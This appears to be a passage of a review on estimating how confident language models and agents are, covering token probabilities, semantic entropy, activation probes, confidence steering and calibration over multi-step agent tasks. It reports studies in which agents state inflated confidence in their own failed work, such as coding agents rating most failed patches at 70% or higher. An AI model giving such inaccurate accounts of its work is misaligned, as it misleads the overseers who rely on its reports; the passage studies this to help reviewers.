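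Paraphrase causes a different distortion, because each wording of an answer has its own probability. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer to a question about the French capital. If a model would always give that answer but spreads its probability evenly over four wordings, each wording gets only 25%. Dividing by length doesn't fix this, because the score still mixes uncertainty about the wording with uncertainty about the answer.

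Even so, token probabilities are a reasonable starting point. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, Nguyen (2026) tested the average token log-probability, which needs no training data, on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was between 0.650 and 0.714 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option exam questions, and between 0.717 and 0.828 on TriviaQA, which has short-answer trivia questions. Nguyen also trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled exam questions to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.662 on the exam questions but only 0.546 on trivia, which it had not been trained on.

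A score with an AUROC of about 0.7 still ranks many wrong answers above correct ones. When Nguyen passed the 40% of exam questions with the lowest scores to a much stronger model, average accuracy rose from 35.8% to 55.8%. But the stronger model was right on 78.7% of all the questions, so passing on a random 40% would have given about 53%. Most of the gain came from the better model, and only about 3 points from the choice of questions. The benefit could be larger with an expert reviewer, because the stronger model probably fails on many of the same questions as the small one.

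### Repeated samples

Because models choose their words partly at random, an operator can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Self-consistency* is the share of samples that agree with a chosen answer. For example, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares three random samples with the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

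Counting agreement is easy when the answers are numbers or letters. For answers in sentences, Farquhar and colleagues group the samples by meaning before they measure how much the samples vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model can judge. If a share $p_k$ of the samples falls in group $k$, the *semantic entropy* is

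$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero when all the samples mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings.

One of their examples is the question of which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gave KRAS G12D instead. Suppose ten samples, all in different words, fall into three groups:

| Meaning of the answer | Samples | Share $p_k$ | $-p_k \ln p_k$ |
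|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.802 |

The semantic entropy is 0.802. If we treated every wording as a separate answer, the entropy would be $\ln 10$, or 2.303, the highest possible value for ten samples. It would be the same if all ten answers named KRAS G12C in different words, whereas the semantic entropy would then be zero.

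Semantic entropy is a property of the question, so it stays at 0.802 whether the agent delivers G12C or G12D. Self-consistency measures agreement with the delivered answer, so it would be 70% for G12C and 20% for G12D. This makes self-consistency the more direct measure for someone reviewing finished work. Semantic entropy is closer to the capability confidence described earlier.

This example uses the "discrete" version, which only counts samples. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers. The two performed about equally well, which is useful because the discrete version works with any commercial service.

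Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' activations. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. These models are now old, but the comparison is unusually broad.

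The grouping can be wrong. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these answers in separate groups and counted the difference as uncertainty, although it probably didn't matter to the person asking.

Repeated samples of longer texts are harder to compare, because two good biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This method was better at telling false claims from true ones than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. However, each claim requires additional model calls, and a long agent report may contain hundreds of claims.

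A more basic limit is that repeated samples only reveal errors that vary from one sample to the next. Farquhar and colleagues call these *confabulations*, meaning wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. If a model learned a common misconception in training, it may give the same wrong answer ten times, which would make the semantic entropy zero.

### Activations

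A language model passes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers attached to it, often thousands of them, which the next layer uses. These are the activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the list $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a probability:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

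*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical way to train a probe. The researchers take a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, run the model on the question followed by each answer, and record the activations at the last token. They train a separate probe for every layer, keep the one with the best AUROC on a development set, and test it on new questions.

Reading uncertainty from activations requires access to the model's weights or a provider that supplies the activations, so it is mostly an option for open-weight models. It also requires labelled answers, but not always many. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of the AUROC obtained with the full dataset on GPT-2, a small early model. Once trained, a probe adds almost no computation to each answer. But each model needs its own probe, because probes trained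 on one model worked poorly or not at all on another.

#### Errors that other methods miss

Probes most clearly outperform other methods on errors that a model makes consistently. Cho and colleagues trained probes on 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. In the four models where they compared methods, semantic entropy reached only 0.55 to 0.60, and P(True) 0.44 to 0.64. A model that has learned a misconception repeats it with high probability in every sample, so its outputs show little uncertainty.

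The advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions. On three other datasets with the model Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a simple classifier on the model's activations scored 0.91 to 0.97.

Cho and colleagues took both the right and the wrong answers from the datasets. An operator needs to judge answers that the model wrote itself, which may be harder. The classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' comparison judged such answers and scored only 0.687, and it scored lower when trained on questions from a different dataset.

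Probes can transfer poorly to new kinds of question. Probes that Cho and colleagues trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to score wrong answers above right ones, and a reviewer would have found more errors by checking the highest-scored answers first. Training on several datasets together raised the averages on the first three to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. An operator should include every major type of work in the training data and test the probe again when the work changes.

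A probe may also succeed largely by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this early in a model's reasoning, before the model had settled on an answer. Once the comparison controlled for question difficulty, activations added little to the ranking of answers across different questions, though they could still separate two answers to the same question. A probe that mainly detects difficulty can still help order a review queue, but a much simpler measure might give the operator a similar ranking.

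Probes can also predict uncertainty instead of correctness. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains them to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer, which saves the compute needed to generate repeated samples. Like semantic entropy itself, such a probe is likely to miss errors that the model makes consistently.

### Why stated confidence departs from the internal signal

If activations contain this much information about correctness, a model could in principle use it when asked for a confidence score. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B often fail to do so. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct, using activations from just before the answer began. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model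 stated when asked only for its confidence. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Moving along one direction raises the predicted accuracy, and moving along the other raises the predicted confidence. The cosine of the angle between two directions $u$ and $v$ measures how closely they align:

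$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity between the two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the directions were nearly at right angles.

This means the signals are largely separate, not that they conflict. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. To check whether the probes had missed other overlap, Miao and Ungar removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The remaining activations kept 96% to 99% of their power to predict stated confidence. The model therefore seems to make little use of the information that best predicts its accuracy when it produces a confidence score.

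The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed another confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and computed an accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two reached +0.26 when they asked only for confidence but fell to −0.63 when they asked for confidence and a solution together. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning, but the joint prompt asked for confidence first, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request to do both tasks may have been enough to cause the drop. Either way, the result is another reason to ask for confidence in a separate message.

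#### Steering one signal to match the other

Steering means adding a chosen set of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations while it writes. To find a vector for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked the model how confident it was on the same questions under 11 instructions, some encouraging caution and others self-belief. They subtracted the average activations behind low stated confidence from those behind high stated confidence. Adding the resulting vector raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. On mathematics problems, for example, Llama's average rose from 45% to 86% when they added the vector and fell to 18% when they subtracted it.

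They used the accuracy probe to set a target for each new question, then chose the amount of steering needed to reach it. The table shows ECE on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

| | Token probability of the answer | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

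Steering cut the ECE of stated confidence by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. Miao and Ungar did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much the steered scores would help a reviewer choose between outputs. They averaged 50 steered statements per question and compared the average with the success rate over 50 attempts, so the experiment concerns capability confidence.

The practical case for steering is weak because the probe's corrected estimate is already a confidence score, and an operator with access to activations could attach it to the output directly. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can contain information about its accuracy even when its stated confidence is a poor guide to it.

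#### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. They measured how strongly the model favored high numbers over low ones at the final token of the prompt, just before the rating.

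They selected cases in which the model was confident but wrong, and in which replacing its answer with the correct one sharply reduced its preference for high numbers. They traced which components changed and found a small group in the middle and later layers that writes the inflated signal at that final token. Removing the 3,000 most important of more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Mostly the same components appeared on all three question sets.

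Replacing the model's answer with the correct one lowered the model's confidence, so Zhao and colleagues tried other replacements in Qwen. The correct answer reduced the preference by 8.5 points on their scale, a different wrong answer by 7.7, and an unrelated phrase of similar length by 8.7. The components therefore respond mainly to whether the model chose the answer, and hardly at all to whether the answer is right. All the answers appeared in the assistant's role, so the role effect that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found cannot explain the difference.

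Weakening the components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the best steering strength reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. But Platt scaling, which needs no access to the model's internals, gave a lower ECE than the circuit edits in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. They say they aimed to explain overconfidence, not to beat existing corrections. They measured ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC.

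These mechanistic results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found a similar group of components in Qwen2.5-7B, but Miao and Ungar leave open whether their findings hold in larger models. Frontier systems may produce confidence scores differently, and some, such as Claude Opus 4.6 in the ConfidenceBench test, state confidence much better than these small models do. Customers of closed systems cannot apply either intervention because they cannot edit the activations.

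### Teaching a model to state its sampling results

Another option is to take repeated samples only during training and teach the model to state what they showed. An operator would then get some of the benefit of ten samples from a single answer. Cacioli (2026) tried this in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, using Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and registered the plan in advance.

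Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and used the number correct to set a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Ordinary self-consistency instead measures agreement among samples, so it needs no answer key.

To avoid training the model on wrong answers, the registered plan kept only questions on which the model's most common answer was correct. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, which met the plan's criteria for stopping the project. The filter had removed nearly all the low confidence targets. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence.

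Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised AUROC on new trivia questions to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not practice with the format. As in Wang and colleagues' work, the training needed examples of low confidence.

The trained model gave almost every answer either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it marked 95% and 22.3% of those it marked 5%. Its scores therefore split the answers into two groups but did not rank them within either group. Accuracy on trivia also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, a large loss in exchange for a better review signal. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Cacioli describes the second experiment as exploratory because it was not part of the registered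 plan. It also used only one model and one training run.

### Cost, access and measured quality

The table compares the sources by what they cost an operator and what access they require. All AUROC figures are for short questions with checkable answers.

| Signal | Extra cost per answer | Access and data needed | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few tokens, or one short extra message | Any service | 0.554 on trivia (Cacioli) |
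| Average token log-probability | Almost none | Token probabilities | 0.650–0.714 on exams, 0.717–0.828 on trivia (Nguyen) |
| P(True) | One extra question, plus samples in some versions | Token probabilities | 0.698 on average (Farquhar and colleagues); 0.44–0.64 on misconceptions (Cho and colleagues) |
| Semantic entropy | About ten more answers and a comparison of their meanings | Any service, for the discrete version | 0.790 on average (Farquhar and colleagues); 0.55–0.60 on misconceptions (Cho and colleagues) |
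| Correctness probe | Almost none after training | Activations and labelled answers | 0.687 on average (Farquhar and colleagues); 0.619–0.837 on trivia (Cacioli); 0.80–0.97 on supplied answers about misconceptions (Cho and colleagues) |
| Confidence trained on sampling results | A few tokens after training | Ability to retrain the model, and an answer key | 0.774 on trivia (Cacioli) |

Rows from different studies are not directly comparable because the models and questions differ, so comparisons within a study are more reliable. In Cacioli's study, the untrained model's stated confidence scored 0.554, the entropy of its first token's probabilities scored 0.701, and probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on the layer and token. Training raised the stated confidence score above the entropy score but not above the best probe's. Cacioli also gives 0.999 for ten samples, but that score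 counts correct samples, which requires the answer key, so reviewers could not use it to decide which new answers to review.

An operator with access to token probabilities can sensibly start with the average log-probability, which needs almost no extra computation and no labels. If a closed service provides only text, repeated samples are the main alternative to stated confidence, and the extra queries are easiest to justify for short, important answers. A probe suits an organization that runs its own model, has labelled past work and is concerned about consistent errors. Repeated sampling may not work well with very few samples. Nguyen measured word overlap between just two answers and got an AUROC of only 0.504 to 0.604, though grouping the answers by meaning might have worked better.

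Combining signals doesn't always help either. On one of Nguyen's models, a simple average of all the signals had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.714 for token probabilities alone, because the weak signals diluted the strong one. Operators who combine signals should fit the weights to past outcomes.

Researchers developed these methods almost entirely for single questions, as Lin and colleagues note in their survey. Token probabilities and probes can still score each message an agent writes. Repeated sampling is harder to apply to agents, because running a long task ten times takes ten times as much compute, and an agent can't safely repeat a step such as sending a payment.

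## Confidence over a multi-step task

An agent may take dozens of steps to fix a software bug or research a question, and a reviewer mostly wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. An operator can collect a confidence score for each step and combine the scores, or ask the agent how likely the task is to succeed. Both methods are harder than scoring a single answer, because the steps depend on one another and nobody knows the outcome until the end.

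### Combining the confidence of steps

Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both do. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent gives each one 50% confidence, so its step scores are calibrated. Multiplying them gives 25% for the whole task. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that this estimate can be too low or too high. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds.

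| What decides the steps | Correlation $\rho$ | Product of step scores | True chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate coin for each step | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One coin, both steps need heads | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One coin, the steps need opposite sides | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |

If the steps succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

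$$\Pr(\text{both}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome. In the coin example, the formula gives $1/4 + \rho/4$. The step scores contain no information about $\rho$, so calibrating them cannot correct the product.

The coin stands for anything the steps have in common. An agent that misreads a client's request at the start will probably carry the mistake into everything that follows, so its steps tend to fail together. Success at one step can also cause failure at another, as when an agent frees up disk space by deleting a file that it needs later. Multiplying the steps' success rates can give a larger error when there are more steps. For ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is 60%, but the true chance that all ten succeed could be anything from 50%, if no two steps ever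 fail together, to 95%, if they always all fail together.

Multiplication does work with a different set of probabilities. If $Y_t$ is 1 when step $t$ succeeds, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } T \text{ steps succeed}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1)$$

Each factor in the formula is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. If two steps both need the same coin flip to land heads, the factors are 1/2 and 1. These probabilities are hard to estimate because an agent in the middle of a task often cannot tell whether its earlier steps succeeded. The formula also counts the whole task as failed if any step fails, although agents often repeat a failed search or repair faulty code.

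Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the built-in expert planner's plan for finishing the chore. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the first 20 steps' success rates was 49.0%, but the actual chance of getting that far without a wrong step was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 13.9% and 27.4%. The product was too low because the wrong steps were concentrated in some of the runs.

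Those products used measured success rates. Multiplying an agent's own confidence scores adds a second source of error, because the scores themselves can be wrong, and this error may be larger. In chains of four short questions, the step scores had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.20, and their product had an ECE between 0.36 and 0.53. In the one condition where Lin and colleagues found correlated errors, inflated step scores had about ten times the effect of the correlation (0.468 against 0.048). A simple model fitted to the step scores removed most of the error without using information about the correlation. An operator who has to combine step scores should therefore use past outcomes to fit the formula that combines them.

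### Calibration at checkpoints

The more direct approach is to ask the agent, at some point during the work, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Let $h_t$ be the history of the task up to step $t$, let $\hat{R}(h_t)$ be the estimate at that point, and let $Y$ be 1 if the task eventually succeeds. The estimate is calibrated at checkpoint $t$ if, for every value $r$,

$$\Pr\left(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = r\right) = r$$

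Lin and colleagues require calibration to hold separately at every checkpoint, among the runs that reach it, because errors at different checkpoints can cancel out. Suppose 100 runs begin and 75 of them succeed. Fifty are still going at step 10, and 30 of those succeed. An agent that states a 70% chance of success at both points is 5 percentage points too low at the start and 10 too high at step 10. If an evaluator pools all 150 estimates, 105 of them (70%) come from successful runs, so the agent appears perfectly calibrated.

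Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the signed gap at each stage, which is the average stated probability minus the success rate. They computed it for four models on recorded runs in which the agent stated its probability of eventual success after each step. Two models answered 300 questions from HotpotQA by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. The other two worked in ALFWorld with at most 50 steps per run, for 512 runs of one model and 416 of the other.

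For comparison, Lin and colleagues fitted a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone.

| Model and task | Success rate | AUROC, stated probability | AUROC, step number | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 points | +29 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | above the baseline | 0.495 | +25 points | +61 points |
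| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 points | +42 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 points | +83 points |

Stated probability did not consistently beat the step number. It ranked runs clearly better for Gemini, but its small advantage for Qwen2.5-32B disappeared once Lin and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. In ALFWorld, the step number was far better. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its failing runs tended to have higher scores than its successful ones.

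The step number predicts the outcome in ALFWorld because successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit. The easiest type of chore took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An operator can get this information from a counter. Most runs still going at late steps are failing, and the agents do not lower their estimates nearly enough, which helps explain why all four models were overconfident at that stage. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints, but the other three models were overconfident too.

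Correcting the scores afterwards did not solve the problem. For Qwen2.5-32B, isotonic regression on the pooled estimates reduced the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late gaps essentially unchanged. For Llama, it reduced the pooled error to almost zero by giving nearly every checkpoint the same value, which left the AUROC at 0.498. In both ALFWorld runs, confidence in individual steps was too low throughout, while late forecasts for the whole task were much too high, so an operator has to check the two signals separately.

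An early warning would be valuable if an agent could give one. The first wrong step came about 35% of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and both models' stated confidence in the action at that step was above 84%. In about 60% of runs with an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps the agents used to undo the damage.

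The ALFWorld results come from small models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested only on short questions, so neither set of results can be assumed to hold for frontier models on longer tasks.

### Asking before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The software changes in this benchmark affect an average of 107 lines in about four files, and automatic tests check whether each change succeeds.

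For each task, a second agent based on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, the second agent had the task description and could look through the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, it had the record of the first agent's steps so far. After the work, it had the task description and the finished patch (the set of code changes), already applied to the code. In another version of this final review, it was instructed to search for bugs before giving an estimate. The second agent could not change the code or run the tests at any stage.

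The table shows the estimates from before and after the work, with 95% intervals for AUROC where Kaddour and colleagues give them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | about 70% | 99% | about 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate after a bug search | about 61% | about 62% | about 47% |
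| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after a bug search | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
| ECE after the work | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a bug search | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models greatly overestimated their chances of success. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. In the ordinary review after the work, 72% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. An operator who accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70% would have accepted most of the failed ones.

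*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern with three other ways of asking agents for their confidence. It concludes that the scores are useful for ranking but need recalibration before being used as probabilities. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, the ranking was also weak.

#### Before against after

For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it. This is surprising, because the agent had the finished patch available when it made the later estimate. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The first estimate was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The later estimate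 rose to 82% because the patch looked sound, but the patch failed.

The evidence for this difference is weak. For both GPT and Claude, the intervals before and after the work overlap widely, and the only interval in the table entirely above 0.5 is Claude's after a bug search. The agreement between the models is suggestive, but they all worked on the same 100 tasks, so it is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate experiments would be. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished work did not noticeably help these models judge it.

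In the terms used earlier for single questions, the estimate before the work is a form of capability confidence, and the estimate afterward is confidence in a particular answer. On these figures, an operator deciding which tasks to give an agent loses little by asking for the estimate at the start, and can avoid attempts that are likely to fail.

#### Falling confidence during the work

Confidence usually fell as the work went on, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Between the first checkpoint and the last, the mean estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. This drop would give an operator poor warning of failure, because average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points throughout. Claude's confidence even fell somewhat further in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

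AUROC stayed near 0.53 for GPT, fell from 0.62 to 0.52 for Claude, and rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for Gemini. A rule that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted GPT's and Claude's good runs about as often as their bad ones.

GPT's results looked better on ECE, which fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first checkpoint and the last because the model's average estimate moved closer to its success rate, while the ranking stayed the same. Claude's mean estimated chance of success rose from 17% three quarters of the way through to 61% for the finished patches. Some of that rise may be because the agent that reviewed the patch did not have the record of how the first agent had arrived at it.

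#### What a search for bugs changed

Asking models to look for bugs before estimating a patch's chance of success lowered the estimates for every model and gave the best calibration of the prompt-only methods that Kaddour and colleagues compared. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return a new type of book identifier. In the ordinary review, the model gave the patch an 85% chance, noting that it added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. When asked to look for bugs first, the model found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the response, and it estimated 25%.

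Lowering the average estimate improves calibration whenever a model is overconfident, even if the bug search finds nothing useful. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop on successful patches with the drop on failed ones. For GPT the drops were almost equal, at 11 and 12 points, so the search had lowered all the scores by about the same amount. Platt scaling, the two-number correction described earlier, improved calibration much more. Applied to the ordinary estimates, it gave an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. Since the ordinary estimates barely separated successful patches from failed ones, the corrected estimates must mostly lie close to the 35% success rate, like System A's constant score in the earlier example.

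For the other two models, the search seems to have found real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With so few successes, neither difference was statistically significant. The search also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Using a different model as the reviewer may not fix the overconfidence. In a smaller comparison on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets of patches. Agreement between models was also a poor sign that a prediction was right. Before starting work, the three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared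 predictions were right.

### Other kinds of work and newer models

Newer versions of all three models have come out since. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was overconfident at every step in Lin and colleagues' search tasks, but its confidence scores ranked the runs better than the step number did.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better rankings. The researchers tested five open-weight models with between 27 billion and 1 trillion parameters: GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5. The agents answered hard research questions in English and Chinese by searching the web and reading pages for up to 80 steps. Each agent stated its confidence at every step, and the researchers compared these scores with whether the final answer was correct.

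At the final step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across combinations of model and question set. It generally did better than token probabilities. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also compared eight complete runs per question. Stated confidence from a single run usually did better than the agreement between those runs, and it took an eighth of the compute.

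The signal was poor earlier in the task. Halfway through, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined several measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

An operator who flagged every run with confidence below 90% would get much more useful flags at the end of a run than halfway through. Of the runs flagged halfway through, 64% went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs, so flagging was little better than picking runs at random. Of the runs flagged at the end, 88% had failed, and these flags caught 76% of the failures. Even then, the confidence scores were far too high, with an ECE of 0.34.

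#### Why early confidence was uninformative

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to the agent's changes of direction. To answer one question, the agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with 70% and then 65% confidence. It then dropped that approach, tried the Nobel Prize clue instead, and combined the clues at the fourth step. The early scores applied to partial searches that the agent later abandoned, so they did little to predict whether it would succeed.

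On BrowseComp, the main English question set, 87% of runs changed direction at least once, with an average of 8.5 changes per run, based on a count of phrases such as "let me try a different approach". Before the last change, confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

If this explanation is right, early confidence should be more useful where an agent cannot easily start again. Li and colleagues tested this on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a computer. Commands change files, so earlier actions limit later ones, and the agents switched approach much less often. Across the three models, AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end.

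These are also coding tasks of a kind, yet the scores were much better than those in Kaddour and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues' agents rated their own work as they did it and had the output of every command. Kaddour and colleagues used separate agents to make the estimates, and these could not run the tests and at the end had only the patch. The tasks also differ in how clearly a failure shows up along the way. Given these differences, it would be a mistake to credit the newer models for the better scores. Asking the same models for both kinds of estimate on the same tasks would help separate the explanations.

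In a small evaluation of 2,004 decisions, the stated confidence of Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash was informative on sets of mathematics, exam and trivia-style questions but of little value on software tasks from SWE-bench Verified. This is tentative evidence that the usefulness of stated confidence depends on the type of work, even when the models stay the same. Two older models and four benchmarks are too few to establish how large the difference is elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to measure the signal on each type of work before relying on it.

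#### Restarting instead of interrupting

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of using the scores. In one, the agent paused to reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80% during a run. In the other, it finished the run and, if its final confidence was below 90%, started again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in both models and on all three question sets. Li and colleagues suggest that pausing adds little because the agents already change direction on their own, and that it may disrupt a change that would have corrected the run.

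Restarting has few drawbacks in web research, where the agent only reads. It is much less attractive when an agent has already sent messages or changed records, so an operator may then need an earlier signal, even if it is weaker.

Operators who run their own models may find a signal of likely success in the activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from activations at the points where an agent chose its actions, and from how the activations changed over the run. On Bash, SQL and Python tasks, these predictions beat methods based on the text of the run. The three models tested had between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold for larger agents.

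### Training step confidence on the final outcome

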